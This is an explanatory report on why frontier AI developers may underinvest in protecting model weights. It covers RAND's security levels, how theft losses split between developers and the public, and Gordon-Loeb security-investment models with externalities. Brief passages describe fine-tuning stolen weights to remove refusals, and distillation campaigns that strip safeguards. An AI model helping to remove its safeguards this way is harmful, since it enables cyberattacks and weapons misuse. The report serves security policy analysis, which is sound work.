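# Economic reasons frontier AI developers may underinvest in protecting model weights

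## What are model weights, and how is their protection measured?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, spend heavily to produce these weights and must then decide how much to spend on protecting them from theft. A standard economic reason to doubt that they will spend enough is that much of the harm from a theft may fall on other people, and a company that counts only its own losses will ignore that harm. Governments also have a stake, because the possible thieves include foreign intelligence services and a stolen model could help with cyberattacks or with work on biological weapons.

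### What a thief gets

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a long fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and turns the result into a prediction of what comes next. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them, using a huge amount of data, until the predictions are good. Almost everything the developer paid for ends up in the weights. The American research organisation RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), whose vocabulary most later work has borrowed.

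All that spending produces a set of computer files, a few terabytes in size for the largest models of 2024. Anyone who can read the files can copy them, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. The owner still has the weights afterwards and may not notice they were copied. Once a copy has spread, the owner can't get it back. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

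To use the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the files.

A developer's safeguards do little to stop someone who has stolen the weights. When a customer uses a model over the internet, every request passes through the developer's own computers, where the developer can filter it, log it or close the account. These controls are not part of the stolen files. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and the weights retain that training. But a thief can train the model a little further on examples of compliance until it rarely refuses. This extra training,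 called fine-tuning, costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and the thief can do it unmonitored on private machines.

A developer can't run its business with the weights locked away, because every machine that answers customers must hold them in memory, and researchers need to work with them too. The defender's one natural advantage is that the weights are large. Copying out a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second, which gives a security team a decent chance of noticing. Several of the strongest protections for weights rely on how long such a large file takes to transfer.

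### Theft, distillation, stolen ideas and open release

A rival can gain some of a model's ability without taking the weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. RAND included distillation in its list of 38 ways to attack a model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a later draft standard for the highest level of protection, counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect because they can be used for distillation. Defending against distillation involves limiting use and scrutinising accounts, since guarding the server room doesn't stop a customer from questioning the model. Distillation also takes work and yields only an imitation, while a thief with the weights has the model itself. "Theft" below means taking the weights.

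Research ideas are another target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, studies how developers could protect the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. They are far harder to guard than weights, because a thief can learn a good idea by overhearing one phone call, which bandwidth limits can't prevent. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. A thief who has those can reuse the method for every later model. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

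Some developers publish their weights on purpose. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported that Chinese companies in particular have embraced this practice. A released model may pose much the same dangers to the public as a stolen one, but security spending could not have prevented them, and guarding the developer's own copy of a public file is pointless. Stealing a closed model adds less harm if anyone can download one that is nearly as good, and RAND listed the availability of comparable capabilities among the things to consider when choosing how well to protect a model.

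### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer protects its weights depends on the attacker. RAND therefore sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined Security Levels 1 to 5 (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest class that a system should stop. The table gives the attacker definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full, and a few of the controls that RAND assigned to each level. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

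| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
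| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with real access | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
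| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Complete separation from outside networks; protection equal to that for top-secret material; eight independent layers |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the lowest security level in the table to the highest, and the kind of defense required changes too. SL1 and SL2 require thorough but ordinary corporate security. At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker already has some advantage, such as a job at the company or knowledge of an unfixed software flaw.

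RAND warned that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices in productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At critical points, the developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware. One SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor, so even a person who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. SL5 adds, among other things, strict limits on who may supply the hardware and software. RAND says only that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of the class it is designed to resist, and that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so for its own class.

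The scale is based on expert judgment, mainly interviews with about thirty specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 controls would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most determined states. So saying that a company "is at SL2" has a fairly firm meaning, but people who knew all the facts could still dispute a claim that it had reached SL5.

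Spending more also doesn't raise a developer's security level as steadily as the numbered levels suggest. RAND stressed that heavy spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. A developer with excellent guards and encryption could still have its weights stolen through a spare copy on a badly protected machine.

The scale may also be becoming outdated. RAND described attackers by the number of skilled people they could employ, and AI systems now do some of those people's work. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers in cyber skill. If so, a small criminal group with a good model could match an attacker in a higher row of the table, and controls that were adequate for SL3 in 2024 might no longer stop every attacker SL3 is meant to stop.

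### Can anyone reach the top level?

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that nobody could yet defend a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states. Developing the missing measures might take about five years and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Part of the obstacle was that some of the necessary products didn't exist. For instance, RAND wanted a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and output only the model's answers, much as banks keep cryptographic keys in sealed hardware.

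The judgment has softened somewhat since then, although the situation has changed little. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Nevo estimated that building such facilities at full scale would cost tens of billions of dollars and thought it unlikely to happen without government support.

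By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues had written a draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort with participants from frontier developers, government and data-centre companies. The task force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft describes a network with no outside connections that holds the weights in sealed enclaves. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights inside the network even if every other defence failed.

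Parts of the plan depend on things that do not exist yet. The draft gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on the host computer's processor for some of their memory protection, and commercial designs do not try to withstand a physical attack on the chip. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than twenty leaders and specialists what the field most needed. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth, two years after RAND had asked for both. Nobody could build SL5 before, but a group of serious people now think they can build it by the end of the decade if work on the slowest parts starts now. For comparison, security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3,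 according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

### How much protection is enough?

RAND deliberately did not say which level a developer ought to reach. SL5 is not right for every model, because security costs money and slows research, and at some point the expense and delay of another layer outweigh the harm it prevents. Where that point falls depends on whose harm one counts.

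Suppose a factory's smoke does $100,000 of damage a year. The owner bears $30,000 of it, through soot on the factory's own stock and compensation to one neighbour who sued. The other $70,000 falls on people in the town, who wash their curtains and see the doctor more often and receive no compensation. A filter that stops the smoke costs $50,000 a year. The owner doesn't install it because it would save the factory only $30,000, although it would leave the town and the factory together $50,000 better off. Economists call the uncompensated $70,000 an externality, meaning a cost of someone's decision that falls on other people. The owner needn't be careless or malicious to make this choice.

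An externality leads to a bad decision when a safeguard is worth its price to everyone together but not to the one who has to pay. If the filter cost $20,000, the owner would buy it out of self-interest, and the townspeople would get clean air for free. If it cost $150,000, nobody should buy it. The externality causes a bad decision only at prices in between.

For model weights, the private loss is the harm a theft does to the developer itself, including any damages it must pay. The external loss is the harm to everyone else that the developer does not have to pay for. A successful lawsuit therefore turns external loss into private loss. Because a theft may never happen, both are measured as expected losses, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A developer underinvests in security if it stops spending when one more dollar would still reduce the total expected loss,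 private and external, by more than a dollar.

Several security specialists already think that developers are in this position. Nevo cites externalities as a reason the market will not produce enough security, and argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromise of their systems could do. Gekker and colleagues call for public money for measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". These are informed opinions, not measurements, and *AI Security Priorities* discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers. On the other hand, weights are very expensive to produce, so a developer's own potential loss might justify a great deal of protection. Even then, a developer may protect its weights enough for its own interests but too little for society's. Whether frontier developers do, and how large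 the shortfall is, depends first on how the loss from a theft is divided between the developer and everyone else.

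## Who bears the loss when model weights are stolen?

After a theft, a developer still has its own copy of the weights and can use it to serve customers and train new models, so it doesn't lose the money it spent on training. Its private loss is the future income it loses plus the extra expenses the theft causes. This loss can be large or close to zero, depending on who steals the weights.

### What the developer loses

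The most direct loss is sales. A thief who sells access to a stolen model has no training costs to recover, so they can charge little more than the cost of running it. The developer loses some customers and may have to cut prices to keep the rest. Developers already feel this kind of pressure from companies that never took their weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, cost far less than the premium models it was challenging (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). In one public ranking, it beat the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks before. A stolen model sold at cost could hurt developers in the same way, and sooner than open models would. A month after K3's release, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described a widespread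 fear that capable, cheap open models would turn AI into a commodity and ruin the frontier developers' margins.

Theft also shortens the developer's lead. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the policy researcher Miles Brundage estimated in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A developer can charge a premium for the best model only while it leads, and a rival with the weights and enough chips could end that lead almost at once.

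The developer also has to find out how the thief got in, rebuild its systems and perhaps delay research in the meantime. Customers who sent it confidential documents may wonder whether the thief saw those too. If the company is publicly traded, its share price may fall, but that fall mostly reflects investors' estimate of the lost sales, repairs and damaged reputation, so adding it to the total would count the same losses twice. People harmed by the stolen model could also sue the developer, though the law makes such claims hard to win.

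### Why the private loss can be small beside the training cost

Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until a successor replaces it after eight months. Two months in, a competitor gets the weights and takes a tenth of the business. The developer loses $20 million a month for six months, or $120 million. Repairs and damage to its reputation add another $50 million, bringing the total to $170 million, about a sixth of the training cost. If the competitor had got the weights after seven months, the lost earnings would have been only $20 million.

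Those figures are invented, but leading models do age that fast. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put models from different years on one scale. Anthropic set a new high on it with Fable 5 in June 2026, beat that with Fable 5.1 around the start of September, and led again with Fable 5.2 in early December. Someone who stole Fable 5 in the summer would have had an outdated product by autumn. A thief with engineers and chips could slow the decline by training the stolen model further, but the owner could also keep training it and has a head start.

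An intelligence agency that steals model weights may use them only for its own work, in which case the developer loses no customers to it. The agency also has good reason to keep the theft secret. Brundage points out that if the public never learns of a hack, users and national security may suffer while the company suffers no financial or reputational harm. If the developer doesn't learn of the theft either, it won't even pay for repairs.

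However, the developer can still lose money when the theft stays secret. A government that stole the weights could pass them to a domestic company, which could study them to improve its own product. The developer would then lose sales to that company without knowing why. The developer bears this loss, but its security team would find it hard to include in a budget request.

### What everyone else loses

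Misuse is the most familiar external loss. Attempts to misuse models that the developer still controlled give some idea of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, that used Claude models to run phishing campaigns, sort through stolen data and rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another case, criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion gang broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

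Anthropic was able to disrupt both operations because the attackers were using accounts on its service. It could not have done so if they had been running stolen weights on their own machines. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against such use, but those safeguards would do little to stop a thief who had the weights.

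Privacy gives governments another reason to want the weights. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as its own model's. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, had uploaded camera footage of a single person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. This exposed a surveillance operation to an American company. An army or spy agency that runs a model on its own computers can use it for targeting, code-breaking or planning without revealing its interests to a foreign company.

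A stolen model can also speed up a rival country's AI research. Anthropic reported that the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and design new models, and that Zhipu, another Chinese company, used it to grade model outputs and filter training data. Both had to use fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic could close. With the weights, they could do as much of this work as their chips allowed. The developer loses part of its commercial lead, and its country loses part of its strategic lead, but nobody compensates the public for the country's loss.

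### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent discovery shows how unevenly the loss from stolen weights can be divided. Much of the encryption on the internet is safe only because certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, and they withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

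In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had already weakened a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, but the December findings concern systems that are. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, though nobody has reported such a theft.

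If a foreign agency stole one of these models and kept it to itself, the developer would lose no sales, because it hasn't released the model. It would bear some of the harm, since it relies on the same encryption as everyone else, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. But most of the harm would fall on others. According to the National Security Agency's advisory, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, national security systems, critical infrastructure and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depend on cryptography. The agency adds that adversaries are already storing encrypted material to read once they can. If a hospital switches to the new standards in 2027, its messages intercepted in 2025 will still be vulnerable.

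In this example, though, a thief might take the findings and leave the model, and limits on outgoing data can't stop the theft of a method that fits in a short document. Other people may also find the same weaknesses without stealing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI made this point, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If China would have found the same weaknesses in six months anyway, a theft brings the harm forward by six months, which is bad but much less bad than causing all of it.

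Both companies say they tightened security around their most capable models after the discovery, so developers do sometimes respond to a danger that falls mainly on others. But they were consulting closely with the government at the time, and it's hard to tell how much they would have done alone.

### Three kinds of thief

| Thief | What it does with the weights | What the developer loses | What others lose |
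|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Fraud, extortion and break-ins; perhaps resells or leaks the weights | Repairs and reputation; many sales only if the weights spread | Often a lot: the victims of the crimes, and more victims with every further copy |
| Commercial rival | Sells access, or improves its own model | The most: customers, high prices and its lead | Little at first, and customers may even gain from lower prices; more if the rival drops the safeguards |
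| State | Spying, cyberattacks, military work, faster research at home | Possibly almost nothing, if the theft stays secret | Potentially the most: other countries' security, and the companies and citizens who depend on it |

These types of thief can overlap, as when a state gives the weights to a domestic company or a criminal sells them to a state. Still, the thief who most harms the developer is probably not the one who most harms everyone else. A company that bases its security spending on its own losses will worry about commercial rivals first.

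### When theft moves money instead of destroying it

One can argue that developers will protect their weights without outside pressure, because the weights are the most valuable thing they own. Brundage expected that single training runs would soon cost more than Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars. By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion. If a theft cost a company of that size even 1% of a year's revenue, the company would lose $650 million, so it would have good reason to spend a lot on preventing theft.

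This argument is right about commercial rivals. It is much weaker for a secret theft by a state, because an owner can lose far less when someone copies an asset than the asset is worth to them.

A developer may even protect its weights too much against a commercial rival. In the earlier example, the developer lost $120 million in sales to the competitor. Suppose the competitor keeps $50 million of that as profit and customers save the other $70 million through lower prices. The developer would pay up to $120 million to prevent the theft. But if everyone's gains and losses count equally, the $120 million gained by the competitor and customers is an external loss of minus $120 million. This cancels the developer's private loss, so spending money to prevent the theft brings society no benefit.

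Few people would accept that conclusion as it stands. If theft were common and went unpunished, companies would have less reason to train expensive models, and everyone would lose the benefits of the models that went untrained. Many people would also refuse to count a thief's profit as a benefit, and a government is unlikely to count a foreign company's profit. Counting the customers' savings but not the competitor's $50 million puts the cost to society at $50 million, which is still well below what the developer would pay to stop the theft.

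Defences against industrial spies also keep out most criminals, so some of a developer's apparently excessive security spending protects the public. It is less clear how much these defences help against states, because stopping the strongest attackers requires measures that a developer would never need against a commercial rival.

### Why the external loss may be smaller than feared

A thief still has to pay to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a possible future in which developers stop scaling up training at about the level of GPT-4 and instead improve results by using a hundred times more computing power on each answer. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two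 years. A thief who wanted to serve as many users as a leading developer would spend far more on running the stolen model than the theft had saved on training.

Ord presented this as one possible path. Developers might also use the extra computing power during training, for instance by letting a model think for a long time about hard problems and then training its successor on the best answers. A thief who stole the successor's weights would get the benefit of that work without paying for it. Running costs also depend on what the thief wants. Competing for millions of customers takes enormous numbers of chips, but an intelligence agency might need answers to only a few very valuable questions. If breaking encryption requires vast computing power, that would exclude a criminal gang but not a major state.

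Open-weight models also limit the harm, especially when they are close behind the best closed models. On 3 December 2026 Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched a score that Fable 5.1 first reached 93 days earlier. Other major open-weight releases since 2024 were mostly two to six months behind when they came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag in September at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cited a figure of four months from the research group Epoch AI. On these numbers, stealing a newly released model gives the thief a head start of three or four months, and much of the harm done after that would probably have happened anyway.

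A thief gets a longer head start by stealing an unreleased model. Raschka compared open models only with publicly available proprietary ones, and noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company waits four months to release a model, a thief who takes it on the first day may be seven or eight months ahead of anything available for download.

General scores can also understate the gap in dangerous skills. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models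 used about 20 of them to run code of their choice, the most serious kind of break-in, and K3 did so with none.

The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison comes close to showing what a thief would have gained over someone who waited for K3's weights. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The results are preliminary and cover few tests, but they fit an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May he put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A gap in May or July may well have narrowed by December, but three months is still too short a gap to assume for hacking.

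Distillation gives a rival much of the benefit of stealing a model's weights without a break-in. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that since its first disclosure in February it had found further distillation campaigns against Claude by seven AI companies based in China. It counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July and over 23 million from Moonshot. These are Anthropic's own counts, and it competes with the companies it accuses, but the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA have also warned about the practice (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

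If a rival can get most of a model's commercial value through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers, it gains less from stealing the weights. Distillation also causes some of the same public harm as theft, because the copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the training exchanges barely mention those subjects.

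Yet distillation seems to be a poor substitute where a theft would do the most harm. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak hacking results. A developer can also make its most sensitive abilities hard to copy. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models it thought were less well guarded. Brundage, who thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can do, expects attackers will still want the actual weights in some cases. And an outsider can't distil a model it can't query. All the distillation campaigns Anthropic found targeted generally available models, and it saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. A foreign company or intelligence service would have to steal a model like that to get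 it.

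## How much would a profit-maximising developer spend on security?

A developer that cares only about profit will keep buying security as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the standard model of this decision. They had customer lists and strategic plans in mind, but the model applies to any information a company would pay to keep secret. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, applies it to algorithms and intellectual property, and model weights are similar enough to both to be covered too.

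### From vulnerability to a spending rule

In the model, the vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack would succeed if the developer spent nothing beyond its existing security. The loss, L, is what a successful attack would cost the developer. Gordon and Loeb multiply this cost by the probability that anyone attacks, but that makes little difference here because somebody will almost certainly try to steal a leading AI model. The expected loss before any new spending is v times L.

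The developer then chooses an amount, z, to spend. The breach function, S(z, v), gives the probability of a successful theft after that spending. Gordon and Loeb set three conditions for it:

- A perfectly safe target stays perfectly safe, so S(z, 0) = 0.
- Spending nothing changes nothing, so S(0, v) = v.
- Every extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before. Enough money can bring the probability as close to zero as the developer likes, though never all the way.

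The result depends mostly on the third condition. It fits a developer that starts with cheap, effective measures, such as a second login factor, and then moves on to measures that cost more for each percentage point of risk they remove.

Spending z lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L, so the developer's net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The benefit rises steeply at first and then flattens out, while the cost rises by a dollar for every dollar spent. The developer gains most at the point where one more dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss. In symbols, that is where

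−S′(z, v) · L = 1,

with S′ standing for the change in the probability of theft per extra dollar. (S′ is negative, hence the minus sign.) If even the first dollar avoids less than a dollar of loss, the developer does best to spend nothing.

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou give a numerical example in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). They use one of the simplest breach functions, S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. The firm in the example has a vulnerability of 0.64 and stands to lose $400,000, and α is 0.00001.

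| Spending | Probability of theft | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss | Loss avoided by one more dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 64% | $256,000 | $256,000 | $2.56 |
| $30,000 | 49% | $196,923 | $226,923 | $1.51 |
| $60,000 | 40% | $160,000 | $220,000 | $1.00 |
| $100,000 | 32% | $128,000 | $228,000 | $0.64 |
| $200,000 | 21% | $85,333 | $285,333 | $0.28 |

The firm stops at $60,000, where its total cost is lowest, and accepts a 40% chance of theft. It could make itself much safer, but not at a price that would pay off. For this breach function, the spending rule gives a general formula:

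z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α,

or zero if vαL is 1 or less. A recent model of cyber risk at companies that deploy AI, *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), leads to the same kind of rule. Below a threshold the company buys no dedicated defence, and above it the budget depends on the square root of the stakes.

The amounts in the example are tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget, but scaling them all up equally wouldn't change any of the percentages. If the loss were $400 million and security cost a thousand times as much for the same effect, the firm would spend $60 million.

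### The 37% ceiling

The firm in the example spends about 23% of its original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of breach functions, the best amount never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. The first family generalises the function above to v/(αz + 1)^β, where β is a second measure of effectiveness. The maximum is 25% when β is 1 and about 30% when it is 2, and it approaches 37% as β grows. In the second family, v^(αz + 1), every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining breach probability. For a very vulnerable target, that percentage can be so small that the best choice is to spend nothing.

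Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every breach function that met their conditions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't by constructing functions that meet all the conditions and justify spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. Without a technical smoothness requirement, the figure can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

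A linear example shows how these counterexamples work. Suppose a developer has an expected loss of $100 million, and a $90 million programme would remove the risk completely, with each dollar removing an equal share of it. Every dollar avoids $1.11 of loss, so the developer should buy the whole programme and spend 90% of its expected loss. Willemson's functions are nearly linear, with just enough curvature to give diminishing returns.

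Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, found that the ceiling holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining probability of theft than the dollar before it. The $90 million programme does not meet this condition. Reducing the probability from 50% to 49% removes a fiftieth of what is left, while reducing it from 2% to 1% costs the same and removes half.

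The proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending. The last dollar avoids one dollar of loss, so it removes a fraction 1/R of what remains. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Undoing all z dollars of spending therefore brings the expected loss back up to at least R · e^(z/R). Since the expected loss started at vL, it follows that

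z/(vL) ≤ (z/R) · e^(−z/R).

The right-hand side has the form y · e^(−y), which peaks at 1/e when y is 1. At that point, the developer spends exactly as much as the expected loss that remains. It spends 37% of its original expected loss on security and still faces another 37% in expected losses, so its net saving is only 26%.

Lelarge expects log-convexity because defences can work as independent layers, each of which stops a fixed share of the attacks that get past the others. A sensible developer first buys the layers that stop the most attacks per dollar, so later layers stop a smaller share of the remaining attacks for the same money. Model weights don't always fit this pattern. If there are copies on two badly protected machines, securing one achieves little until the developer secures the other. The second half of the spending then reduces risk more than the first half, and the ceiling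 may not hold.

A developer may also face some risk that it can't remove at any price, such as an attack by the most capable states. Gordon and Loeb noted that the ceiling still holds in that case. It is lower, because only the removable part of the expected loss can justify spending.

The 37% is a maximum, and the most profitable amount to spend is often far lower. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, gives the example of an appliance manufacturer with information worth $100 million and a 60% chance of losing it to a breach. The company keeps spending as long as each additional $1 million reduces its expected loss by more than $1 million. The fourth million reduces it by $1.35 million, but the fifth would reduce it by only about $730,000, so the company stops at $4 million, about 7% of its initial $60 million expected loss.

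The expected loss is smaller than the loss people usually talk about. Gordon and Loeb remarked that security vendors naturally emphasise the potential loss, which is typically about ten times the expected loss. The developer in the earlier example would lose $170 million if a competitor got its weights. If the chance of that theft is one in ten, the expected loss is $17 million. With a log-convex breach function, a profit-maximising developer would then spend at most about $6.3 million on additional security, even though the model cost $1 billion to train.

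### Adding everyone else's loss

So far L has been the developer's private loss, L_P. In their 2015 paper, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou add the external loss, L_E, and look for the spending that is best for society as a whole. The mathematics hardly changes, because the total loss, L_P + L_E, takes the place of L. The total also equals (1 + γ)L_P, where γ is the externality ratio, L_E divided by L_P.

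A developer that considers only its own losses stops spending on security when the next dollar would avoid just one dollar of those losses. That dollar would also avoid γ dollars of other people's losses, so if γ is 10, the developer forgoes spending that would avoid $11 of expected harm per dollar. This holds for any breach function, as long as the developer spends something and has chosen the amount that is best for itself.

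How much more the firm ought to spend depends on how fast the returns to further spending diminish. The next table continues the example, in which the private loss is $400,000 and the firm chooses to spend $60,000.

| Externality ratio (γ) | Total loss from a theft | Best spending for society | Shortfall | Avoidable cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $60,000 | None | None |
| 1 | $800,000 | $126,274 | 52% | About $27,000 |
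| 10 | $4.4 million | About $430,700 | 86% | About $859,000 |
| 100 | $40.4 million | About $1.51 million | 96% | About $13.1 million |

The spending figures for ratios of 0 and 1 come from the 2015 paper. Those for 10 and 100, and everything in the last column, are new calculations using the same formulas. The avoidable cost is how much the sum of spending and expected losses would fall if the firm spent the best amount for society instead of $60,000.

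With a ratio of 1, that move would cost the firm $19,411 and make everyone else $46,863 better off, so the firm has no reason to make it unless someone pays or compels it to. At higher ratios, the percentage shortfall becomes a poor guide to the damage. Between ratios of 10 and 100, the shortfall rises only from 86% to 96%, while the avoidable cost grows about fifteenfold.

For this breach function, the shortfall is at least 1 − 1/√(1 + γ) whatever the values of v, α and L_P, as long as society would want any spending at all. This minimum is 29% when γ is 1, 70% when γ is 10 and 90% when γ is 100. The shortfalls in the example are larger because its firm isn't far above the threshold at which it would spend nothing.

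A different breach function can give much smaller shortfalls. Suppose every $18,300 of security halves the remaining probability of theft, however low it already is, as in Gordon and Loeb's second family. With the same starting vulnerability and private loss, the firm again spends $60,000. Society would be best served by spending about $78,300 with a ratio of 1, $123,400 with a ratio of 10 and $181,900 with a ratio of 100, so the shortfalls are 23%, 51% and 67%. They are smaller because each doubling of the total loss justifies only one more halving of the risk, which costs $18,300.

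So even someone who knew that the external loss equalled the private loss, and that the firm spent $60,000, couldn't tell whether that was three quarters of the right amount or less than half. They would also need to know what the next $60,000 would achieve.

### Does the ceiling apply to the increase?

For log-convex breach functions, the best spending for society is also at most 37% of the total expected loss, private and external. The proof limits only total spending, so counting the external loss can raise the best spending by more than 37% of the expected external loss, contrary to the abstract of the 2015 paper. A regulator therefore can't use the abstract's figure to limit how much extra spending to demand.

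If the private loss in the example is reduced to $156,250, vαL is exactly 1, so the first dollar of security spending only just pays for itself and the firm spends nothing. Adding an external loss of the same size raises the best spending for society from zero to $41,421. The expected external loss is 0.64 times $156,250, or $100,000, and 1/e of that is $36,788, so the increase exceeds the supposed limit by more than $4,600. Total spending is still only 21% of the total expected loss of $200,000, well within the ceiling that the proof establishes.

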